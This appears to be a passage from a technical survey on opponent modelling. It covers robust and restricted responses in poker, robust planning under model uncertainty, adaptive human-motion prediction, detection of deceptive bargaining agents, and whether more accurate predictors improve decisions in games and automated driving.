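The equilibrium strategy, which ignores the opponent's habits, averaged 56, so a restricted response is much safer than a best response but not always better than the equilibrium strategy. The restricted response to A60 has a high average because of its result against A60. Against the other seven programs, it won about 7 on average, compared with 51 for the equilibrium strategy. If those seven are equally likely, it wins more on average than the equilibrium strategy when the chance of facing A60 is above about 8 per cent.

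Johanson and colleagues also let a program choose among four counter-strategies during matches of 1,000 hands. Against two unfamiliar opponents, the program earned more than the equilibrium strategy when it chose among restricted responses, but did poorly when it chose among best responses.

### Trusting the model only where there is data

A single value of $p$ treats the estimate as equally reliable everywhere. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009), this caused problems with fewer than 100,000 observed hands, when raising $p$ made i's strategy more exploitable and less profitable against the real opponent. One reason was that the model assumed a default action in situations i had never observed, where the opponent often acted differently. Even with a million hands, a high $p$ made i's strategy fit the model's errors.

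Their solution gives each situation $I$ its own probability. One version uses

$$p(I) = p_{\max}\,\frac{n_I}{s+n_I}$$

where $n_I$ is the number of times that i has seen j act in that situation and $s$ is a constant. In a situation that i has never observed, $p(I)$ is zero and i plans for the worst. A similar rule, which raises $p(I)$ in a straight line over the first ten observations, worked with anything from 100 to a million hands. With only 100 or 1,000 hands, i gained very little over the equilibrium strategy, but it took little extra risk as long as $p_{\max}$ was below 1.

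Johanson and Bowling show that the formula also has a Bayesian meaning when $p_{\max}=1$. Agent i is then planning for the choice of Dirichlet starting counts, with a total of at most $s$, that is worst for i. In the earlier record of 20 rounds, j opened the left door twice, listened 15 times and opened the right door three times. If $s$ is 5, then $p$ is 0.8. Depending on how the five starting counts are divided among the actions, the estimated probability of listening is between 0.60 and 0.80, and that of opening the left door is between 0.08 and 0.28.

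### Is a hostile alternative too cautious?

Ganzfried and Sun instead have agent i play a best response to the mean of its distribution over j's possible strategies. As explained earlier, only the mean matters for a single move, so being unsure of j does not by itself make i more careful. The approach is optimal if i's prior is right, but it offers no protection if the prior is wrong.

They tested it in a small card game. Agent j holds a king or a jack with equal probability and bets 10 dollars or 1 dollar. Agent i always holds a queen, calls or folds, and never sees j's card. Against opponents drawn from i's prior, i broke even on average, while the equilibrium strategy lost 0.375 per hand and a player who knew j's strategy won about 0.50. Watching 25 hands did not improve i's result, because the prior treated the king and the jack alike and i could not tell from the bets alone which card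 went with which bet. Calling therefore remained i's best response however many hands it had watched.

Ganzfried and Sun accept that a best response to an estimate can be fragile, but they find it "excessively conservative" to assume that j might play perfectly against i. They argue that if i is fairly confident in its model of j, it should ask what happens when j differs slightly from that model. They show that i's payoff changes by less than $\epsilon$ if each of j's probabilities is off by less than $\epsilon/(MN)$, where $M$ is the largest absolute payoff and $N$ is the number of j's options.

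This is reassuring for a single move. Over several moves, however, $N$ is the number of j's complete plans, and with three actions in each of ten situations there are 59,049. The poker results also suggest that small differences can matter. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run, yet the best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, about 30 per cent less than the 106 won by the best response to S1239.

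The hostile opponent is also less extreme than it sounds, because for a single move, giving it a weight of $1-p$ means that j's overall action distribution can differ from the estimate by at most $1-p$ in total variation. With $p=0.95$, i is preparing for an error of up to 0.05, which is close to what Ganzfried and Sun recommend. The theorem on restricted responses also means that i does not have to believe in the hostile opponent, because assuming one is a way to find the most profitable strategy at a given level of risk. But if i has good reason to think that j will never try to exploit it, i gains little by giving up profit to reduce exploitability.

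### Checking a strategy before playing it

In small games, agent i can compute a strategy's worst case before using it. Li and Huang (2026) base their method on this check in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*. Agent i starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts j's actions. It treats a habit as real only when a confidence interval for its frequency lies more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency, and then it assumes the smallest deviation the interval allows. Next, i computes restricted responses for several values of $p$ and rejects any whose exploitability exceeds a fixed limit.

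A wrong model can then make i miss an opportunity, but it cannot push the expected loss per hand above the budget, even if j knows i's strategy. In Leduc poker, the method gained 6.2 times as much as a rule under which i waited for strong evidence and then exploited the opponent fully. Under that rule, i never exploited any of 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and spread over many situations. Mixing a best response with the equilibrium strategy, using the same model, exceeded the budget by a factor of 13.6. In short matches of a larger version of Leduc poker, i often had too little evidence to confirm any habit, so it kept playing the equilibrium strategy.

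A budget can also grow during play. According to *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025), Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that i can safely risk as much as it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes.

### Planning for a set of estimates

Robust planning extends this caution to games that are not zero-sum. Agent i considers every action distribution $q$ within a distance $\rho$ of its estimate $\hat q$, and chooses the plan with the best worst case:

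$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{q:\,d(q,\hat q)\le\rho} V(\pi,q)$$

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines such an uncertainty set for transition probabilities, containing all values that are plausible given the data. The transitions can include j's behaviour, as in the earlier limits on the loss.

The tiger game shows how the choice depends on $\rho$. In the earlier case, i believes "tiger left" with probability 0.85, hears a growl and a creak from the left, and has one step remaining. It estimates a probability of 0.009 that j opened the left door, 0.966 that j listened, and 0.025 that j opened the right door. The most harmful error, in total variation, moves probability from listening to opening the left door, because the creak is then evidence that the tiger has moved. For each $\rho$, i updates its belief under this worst distribution and compares opening the right door with listening,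 which always loses 1 point.

| $\rho$ | Lowest belief in "tiger left" | Worst-case payoff from opening | i's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.956 | 5.2 | open |
| 0.02 | 0.936 | 3.0 | open |
| 0.05 | 0.917 | 0.8 | open |
| 0.10 | 0.897 | −1.3 | listen |
| 0.20 | 0.878 | −3.4 | listen |

The choice changes at about 0.09. Listening, the cautious action, gives up 6.2 points if the original estimate was right and saves at most 5.5 points, if j is certain to have opened a door.

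*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) suggests using confidence intervals to choose $\rho$. If j acts with the same probabilities every round, then by a standard bound i must see about 290 actions to be 95 per cent sure that its error is below 0.09. If i only hears creaks, it needs about 400 rounds. In *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025), the sets shrink as data accumulate, so the plan becomes less cautious. The worst-case value is guaranteed only if the true probabilities lie inside the set. Many methods let the error differ for every state and action, which simplifies the computation but makes i plan as if its estimate were wrong in the most harmful direction everywhere at once.

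The set should include actions that i has never seen. Li, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Learning for Robust Markov Decision Process with a Mismatched Generative Model*, give an example with two actions, where the better action changes once the allowed error exceeds 0.02. The danger comes from a state with probability zero in the training model. Two robust learners that gathered experience by playing in that model never reached the state, so they did not learn to avoid the risk. Their own method found the right action because it could sample any state directly.

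The same issue affects the choice of distance. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) avoids the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it would leave out actions that the expected strategy never uses. In one of the paper's examples, a driverless car approaches a parent and child at the roadside. In one equilibrium the car keeps its speed and the family waits, but even a small chance that they cross makes keeping its speed a bad choice for the car. If both sides prepare for the worst, the car stops and the family waits. With a set of moderate size, the car slows down while the family waits.

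### Noticing that predictions are failing

A robot moving near people can adjust its caution as it goes. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a small drone whose model assumes that a person will walk straight to a known goal. The drone predicts each step with the softmax rule, where $\beta$ sets how consistently the person takes the best step. Fisac and colleagues treat $\beta$ as a measure of how well the model fits, whatever the reason for a poor fit. The drone keeps a belief over about ten values of $\beta$ and updates it after every step. If the person leaves the expected path, the drone gives more weight to low values and its prediction spreads out.

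The effect can be quick. Suppose i can see j's actions in the tiger game and gives equal weight to $\beta=0$ and $\beta=1$. Agent j has one step left and a belief of 0.85, so i expects it to listen with probability 0.66. If j opens the right door, the weight of $\beta=0$ rises to 0.99, and i would expect j to listen with probability only 0.34 in the same situation. j would then have to act as expected about four times to bring the weights back to even.

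Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them with a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive drone with one that always relied on its model and one that never did. When people walked straight to the known goal, all three did about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the drone had no information about, the adaptive drone usually kept further away from them than the other two and reached its own goal sooner. When people walked to an unknown goal, it kept about as far away as the other two but was several seconds faster.

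The drone that always treated its model as unreliable was therefore not the safest. This may be because a very spread-out prediction gives each place a low probability, and the drone accepted any plan with an estimated collision risk below 1 per cent. Because the walks were recordings, the test could not measure how people would react to the drone.

### When the other agent misleads i on purpose

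Confidence tracking checks for behaviour that the model explains badly, but a deceptive agent can choose behaviour that a wrong model explains well. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an I-POMDP for a bargaining game. In each of 12 rounds, j offers i a share of one unit of money and keeps the rest if i accepts. If i refuses, neither gets anything. Agent i thinks that j either makes random offers or is a simple bargainer that starts low and raises its offer when i refuses. Refusing does not affect random offers, so if j makes them, i's best response is to accept every one.

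An agent j that can simulate i's reasoning exploits this. It begins with a generous offer, which a simple bargainer would hardly ever make, so i concludes that j is random. Then j cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one, so the low offers do not change i's belief. Agent j kept 40 to 70 per cent more than i expected.

In a zero-sum game, a limit on exploitability would also limit what j could gain by such a trick. Here it would be useless, because the worst case for i is to receive nothing however it plays. Alon and colleagues instead give i two tests and a threat:

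1. Agent i checks whether j's offers look typical of each candidate. It compresses the list of offers with a file-compression program and compares the result with simulated lists. A long run of identical low offers compresses too well to be random.
2. It checks whether its own total reward is within the range that it would expect from each candidate.
3. If no candidate passes both tests, i refuses all further offers.

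Refusing everything hurts i too, but j can foresee the refusal and so has a reason to hold back. In one setting, the ratio of j's earnings to i's fell by more than 40 per cent. Agent j knew how the tests worked and still posed as a random sender, but to pass the tests it had to vary its offers and leave i enough money.

Stricter tests caused more false alarms, in which agent i refused offers from senders that were random and lost money it could have accepted. Against one kind of deceiver, some settings cut i's reward by more than half compared with having no tests. The best setting was different for each kind of sender, so i would have to know which kind it was facing to choose the best one.

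## When does a better estimate lead to better decisions?

Agent i can also deal with a poor estimate by improving it, with more data or a better predictor. This earns i nothing unless it then acts differently. Let $U(a,m)$ be what i expects to earn from action $a$ if model $m$ of agent j is true. Finding out for certain which model is true is worth

$$\mathbb{E}_m\big[\max_a U(a,m)\big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}_m\big[U(a,m)\big]$$

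which is zero if one action is best under every model that i considers possible.

Suppose agent i believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is behind the left door, and has two steps left. It correctly estimates that j will open the left door with probability 0.009, listen with probability 0.966 and open the right door with probability 0.025. Agent i listens, and can then give up some reward for a perfect report of what j has just done. The table gives the most reward that i should give up for the report.

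| i hears | Belief if j listened | Belief if j opened a door | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| growl and creak from the left | 0.970 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| growl from the left, silence | 0.970 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| growl from the right | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 |

After a growl from the right, i should listen again whatever j did, so the report is worth nothing. After a growl from the left, i intends to open the right door. If i learned from the report that j had opened a door, it would not open the right door, which would save it 5.5 points. j's having opened a door is a real possibility after a creak but very unlikely after silence. Averaged over all the sounds i might hear, the report is worth 0.09 points. In the same situation, replacing the rough estimate of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 with the correct probabilities was worth 0.46 points, about five times as much as learning j's exact move afterwards.

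### Grouping models that lead to the same decision

Two models of j are behaviourally equivalent if j would act the same way under both in every situation. If i's payoff depends only on what j does, i can treat the two as one model. With one step left, for example, j listens whenever its belief is between 0.1 and 0.9, so its infinitely many beliefs fall into three groups, one for each action.

With two steps left, a j that ignores i listens first, then acts on its belief and the next growl. Its beliefs now fall into five groups, with boundaries at about 0.02, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.98. Beliefs of 0.7 and 0.9 are in the same group, so at either one j will open the right door if the next growl comes from the left and listen again if it comes from the right.

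Grouping helps most in long games. Each belief that i ascribes to j splits according to what j might have heard, so the number of models can grow exponentially with time. If i keeps one model from each group and gives it the group's total weight, i's predictions stay the same.

Pynadath and Marsella (2007), in *Minimal Mental Models*, go further and ask what it would cost i to confuse two models. If $\pi(m)$ is i's best response to model $m$, the cost of relying on $m'$ when $m$ is true is

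$$L(m' \mid m) = U(\pi(m),m) - U(\pi(m'),m)$$

Their program checks each candidate $m$ in turn and adds it to i's list only if this loss in i's payoff exceeds a threshold $\theta$ for every $m'$ already there. With $\theta=0$, the program ignores differences in j's behavior only when they don't affect i's payoff. A higher threshold gives a shorter list with a limited loss in payoff.

One test of this used a simulated classroom. A bully decides whether to pick on a victim, knowing that an onlooker may laugh and the teacher may punish someone. The bully's model of the teacher consists of three weights for how much the teacher cares about each pupil. Varying the weights in steps of 0.1 gives 66 possible models. The teacher has 2,401 possible punishment policies, but only eight occurred across all combinations of 66 kinds of bully and 66 kinds of teacher.

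Grouping by behaviour left each bully with four or five models of the teacher, and grouping by expected loss left two to four. Seven kinds of bully needed only one model if they accepted an expected loss of up to 10 per cent, so they could stop modelling the teacher altogether. Another kind still needed four models at a tolerance of 25 per cent. The information a bully needs depends on its goals. A bully that cares only about hurting the victim can ignore whether the teacher would punish the bully, but it needs to know whether the teacher would punish the onlooker, because that could discourage the onlooker from laughing.

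Dropping models is riskier if i also has to learn about j. Suppose the bully's payoff is the same whether or not the teacher punishes the onlooker, and the bully keeps only a model in which the teacher never punishes the onlooker. If the teacher then does so, Bayes' rule fails because the bully's model gave that action zero probability. Pynadath and Marsella's experiment covered a single incident, so this problem did not arise.

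Finding the groups also takes computation, because i has to solve every model and compare whole plans, which grow exponentially with the number of steps. *Utilizing Partial Policies for Identifying Equivalence of Behavioral Models* (Zeng, Doshi and colleagues, 2011) compares only the first part of each plan and then checks how close j's beliefs are where the comparison stops. Comparing less of the plan saves time but can make i's decisions worse.

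### Predicting a rival's destination in fog

The value of a prediction also depends on what i already knows. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) studies this in a game where two players compete for food on an 11 by 11 grid. Players cannot see through walls, and they see up to five cells away in thin fog but only two in thick fog. A player scores one goal for each piece of food it reaches first, or half a goal if both players arrive together. One map has five pieces close together in the middle, and the other has seven scattered among walls. Two equally good players would average 2.5 goals each on the first map and 3.5 on the second.

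The predictor is a transformer that reads up to 50 of the learner's past observations and gives each cell a probability of being the opponent's destination. To train it, a program labels every step of each finished game with the food the opponent reached next. Like LIAM's encoder and decoder, the predictor needs information in training that the learner lacks during play. The learner receives the probabilities as an extra map, alongside what it sees of the walls and food. Petran and Edelkamp first trained the predictor on games between programmed players, because a learner that starts with useless predictions learns to ignore them and rarely recovers.

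They trained the learner against a greedy opponent, which heads for the nearest food unless it estimates that the learner is closer. They compared this learner with one that had no predictor, using three random seeds per configuration. They also varied how the learners updated their estimates of a move's value. One-step updates use only the next reward and the learner's estimate of what follows. Three-step updates use the next three rewards, so the learner identifies sooner which moves lead to food.

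The table shows how many more goals the learner with predictions scored on the scattered map. In the columns marked "blanked", Petran and Edelkamp replaced the trained learner's predictions with zeros during play. The simple opponent picks food at random. The tracker sees through the fog and races to the food nearest the learner.

| Opponent | Fog | Three-step | Three-step, blanked | One-step | One-step, blanked |
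|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| greedy | thick | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.71 | +0.28 |
| greedy | thin | +0.41 | −0.07 | +1.50 | +0.84 |
| simple | thick | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.66 | +0.42 |
| simple | thin | +0.52 | +0.28 | +1.16 | +0.92 |
| tracker | thick | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.52 | +0.52 |
| tracker | thin | +0.02 | −0.10 | +1.13 | +0.87 |

Both learners trained well with three-step updates. The predictions then helped against the two foragers but made little difference against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp explain that a forager's destination is new information for the learner, whereas the tracker's destination depends on the learner's own position, which the learner already has. The thick-fog result for the tracker is uncertain because its standard deviation across seeds was 0.39 goals.

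Blanking the predictions after training shows how much of the learner's advantage came from better training and how much from using the predictions during play. Any advantage that remains must come from training, because the learner no longer has the predictions. With three-step updates, the advantage disappeared in five of the six cases, so in those cases it came from using the predictions during play. With one-step updates, the learner without predictions often trained badly, and much of the other learner's advantage remained after blanking. Against the tracker in thick fog, all of it remained.

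The fall from +0.64 to −0.47 still overstates how much the predictions helped. The learner had come to rely on a map whose probabilities always add up to one, and it had never been given a map of zeros. With its map zeroed out, it did worse than a learner that had never had predictions. Petran and Edelkamp accept that the drop combines the loss of information with the effect of an unfamiliar input. The original gain of 0.64 is a better measure because it compares two learners that each played with the inputs they had trained on.

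Other information can replace the predictions. When both learners also had a map of where the food and the opponent probably were, the advantage from having the predictions against the greedy opponent in thin fog fell from 0.96 to 0.04 goals, averaged over the two kinds of update. In thick fog, it fell only from 0.90 to 0.60. On the crowded map, which had more food, the predictions added at most 0.23 goals wherever the learner without them trained successfully, because a player that loses a race there can soon find more food.

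Petran and Edelkamp list several limitations. They used only three seeds and excluded one failed run of the learner without predictions from the paired comparisons. The opponents followed fixed rules, and the only task was grid foraging. They tested one family of learning methods and did not compare their predictor with other published ones. The predictor also summarises past observations that the other learner never sees, so the more stable training may come from this extra memory rather than from predicting destinations.

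### Partner models without a predictor

If a model of j is useful only when i can act on it, an agent trained on reward alone should learn more about its partner when it can use that knowledge more. Mon-Williams and colleagues tested this in Overcooked with agents that had a recurrent memory but no module for modelling others. Partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served soup. The agent could tell its partner which of the two jobs to do, so knowing the partner's speeds helped it divide the work.

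To find out what the agent's memory contained, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to predict the partner's speeds from it. At the start of an episode, the classifiers did no better than ones trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose as the agent worked with its partner, most of all for agents that had trained with many partners and could assign jobs. It was lower for agents that had trained with only one partner, and lowest for agents that had trained with many partners but could not assign jobs. Being able to use the information therefore seems to have mattered more than training with many partners.

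A classifier can find information that an agent never uses, so the agents' behaviour is important evidence too. Agents trained with many partners were better at giving each partner the job it did faster, even when the partner was unfamiliar. In another test, a partner that prepared food faster was replaced halfway through by one that served faster. Soup production recovered after the switch, and the agent moved the new partner mainly to serving.

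Some agents could sense only their own position, direction and cell, and what they were carrying. Those trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. The scores suggest that an agent can adapt to a partner it never sees by noticing how the work progresses. However, a partner's speed is much simpler than its action distribution, and all the tests used one game.

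### Opponents that often act at random

Some agents are hard to predict because their behaviour is partly random. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Opponent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, criticise methods such as LIAM for trying to predict every step as accurately as possible. Their alternative, UAOM, trains one encoder with two decoders. One decoder makes a single guess at what the opponent observes, and the other gives a probability distribution. A second encoder learns to predict i's next observation and reward, which the opponent's actions influence. A penalty discourages abrupt changes in the encoders' outputs between steps, and i's policy uses both outputs.

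Yang and colleagues tested UAOM in cooperative, competitive and mixed games against opponents that followed the softmax rule. Opponents chose an unexpected action 60 per cent of the time at the most random setting and 35 per cent at a milder one. UAOM earned more than LIAM and three other methods at both settings, with a larger lead against the more random opponents. It also did best in Overcooked with ten simulated partners built from recordings of human play, but it did not play with people directly.

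These results don't show that precise predictions were LIAM's problem. LIAM's log loss already rewards correct probabilities, even for a random opponent, and UAOM trains both of its decoders on actions with the same kind of loss. Yang and colleagues removed each part of UAOM in turn and found that every part contributed, so some of the gain may come from learning how the game responds to i's actions. They also prove that i's expected reward depends on the parameters of its policy and models, and conclude that better models can improve its decisions. But a model can become more accurate without changing any decision.

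### Do more accurate predictors produce better driving?

Researchers on automated driving usually score a predictor by its average displacement error, the average distance between the predicted and actual positions of a road user. Two predictors with the same error can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a pedestrian is walking at 1 metre per second towards a crossing point 4 metres away, and a vehicle needs 4.5 seconds to get past that point. One predictor assumes a walking speed of 0.75 metres per second and the other 1.25, so their position errors are always equal. The first predicts that the pedestrian will arrive after 5.3 seconds, so the vehicle goes ahead and gets in the pedestrian's way. The second predicts arrival after 3.2 seconds, so the vehicle correctly waits.

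Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues found large differences in speed error among predictions with the same displacement error (*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, 2026). In their experiment, 80 people worked in pairs to build block towers in a small space while a robot moved among them. The robot used the same planner with four different predictors, and in a fifth condition it did not perceive people at all. When prediction error was lower, the people and the robot together were slightly less productive, and the people moved more smoothly but did not report feeling more comfortable.

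*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) tested one driving planner with three learned predictors in 9,059 traffic scenarios. For each predictor, driving tended to be somewhat worse overall in scenarios where displacement error was lower, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.40. Lower error was linked mainly to slower and jerkier driving, and the correlation with collisions was close to zero. These results don't show that accuracy causes worse driving, because each correlation compares different scenarios for a single predictor. Slow traffic, for example, may be easy to predict and also delay the car.

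Da and colleagues propose a score that rewards accurate predictions in simple scenes and a wide spread of predictions in dangerous ones, where a planner should prepare for several possible movements. The score correlated positively with driving quality, but only weakly (0.18 to 0.27).

A more direct test is to change the predictions but not the planner. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) gave several planners their usual predictions, the other road users' actual future movements, or no predictions. The table shows driving scores out of 100 for four planners with learned predictions, in 1,118 ordinary scenarios and 80 difficult ones. The other cars were simulated and reacted to the planner's car.

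| Planner | Ordinary: learned | Ordinary: perfect | Ordinary: none | Difficult: learned | Difficult: perfect | Difficult: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP | 68.2 | 64.0 | 54.8 | 37.3 | 25.1 | 21.7 |
| GameFormer | 35.0 | 34.8 | 26.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| GameFormer with DIPP | 81.0 | 81.2 | 51.1 | 21.3 | 19.0 | 13.2 |
| DIPP | 77.7 | 79.0 | 56.9 | 21.3 | 12.9 | 13.1 |

Removing the predictions lowered every score, but perfect predictions did not reliably raise scores and sometimes lowered them. Correct information would not make an ideal planner do worse, so these planners must have used it badly, possibly because they had learned to work with the kinds of errors their own predictors make.

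A planner that follows fixed rules does not have this problem. One such planner, PDM-Closed, assumes that other road users keep their current speed. In ordinary scenarios where the others followed recorded paths, it scored 92.8, compared with 93.8 when given perfect predictions and 41.1 when given none. The constant-speed assumption therefore brought most of the benefit of perfect predictions, as a rough estimate did in the tiger game.

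PDM-Closed also shows why a planner may be unable to use a good prediction. It chooses among 15 candidate paths along its current lane, so it can't change lanes however good the prediction is. When Distelzweig and colleagues increased the number of candidates to 60 and included paths in neighbouring lanes, its score in the difficult scenarios rose from 41.9 to 63.7. With 60 candidates all in its current lane, it scored only 43.0.

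Displacement error can also mislead when researchers use it to judge a car's own plan. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) compares one driving model's plans with the routes that human drivers took. The plans were typically closer to the human route in runs that ended in a collision (1.2 metres away) than in completed runs (2.0 metres).

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) gives two more reasons why a predictor that is more accurate on recorded data may not improve driving. Predictions influence how the car drives, and other drivers react to its driving, but vehicles in a recording cannot. A more accurate predictor may also take longer to run, which leaves the car less time to respond. In the firefighting experiments, modelling fewer neighbours also raised rewards by leaving more time for planning.

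### Comparing the results

In several of these experiments, a prediction was useful when it gave the agent new information that it could act on. Knowing where the tracker was going added little to what the learner could already see, and a planner with no lane-changing path could not act on a gap in the next lane. Average accuracy doesn't measure whether information is new to the agent or whether the agent can act on it. This also fits the earlier result for TransAM, in which the return barely fell when predictions were much less accurate.

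The experiments give conflicting results on whether an agent needs predictions at all. Every driving planner did worse without them, but Stratton and colleagues' robot reached more of its goals when it ignored people than when it used any of the four predictors. This probably worked because people walked around the robot, which never moved faster than 0.3 metres per second, but a car cannot rely on others to get out of its way. People also reported more discomfort when the robot ignored them than when it used a transformer, the only learned predictor.

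Results also differ on whether perfect information helps. In the ToM2Vec experiment, an agent that knew its partner's real intention and next action scored higher than one that had to infer them, but perfect predictions did not reliably help the driving planners. The test method may explain part of this difference. Giving a trained planner perfect predictions changes its usual input, as blanking the predictions did for Petran and Edelkamp's learner, so the score depends partly on how well the planner handles the change. Retraining the planner for each predictor would avoid this problem, but differences in score could then come from the training, as they did with one-step updates in the foraging game.
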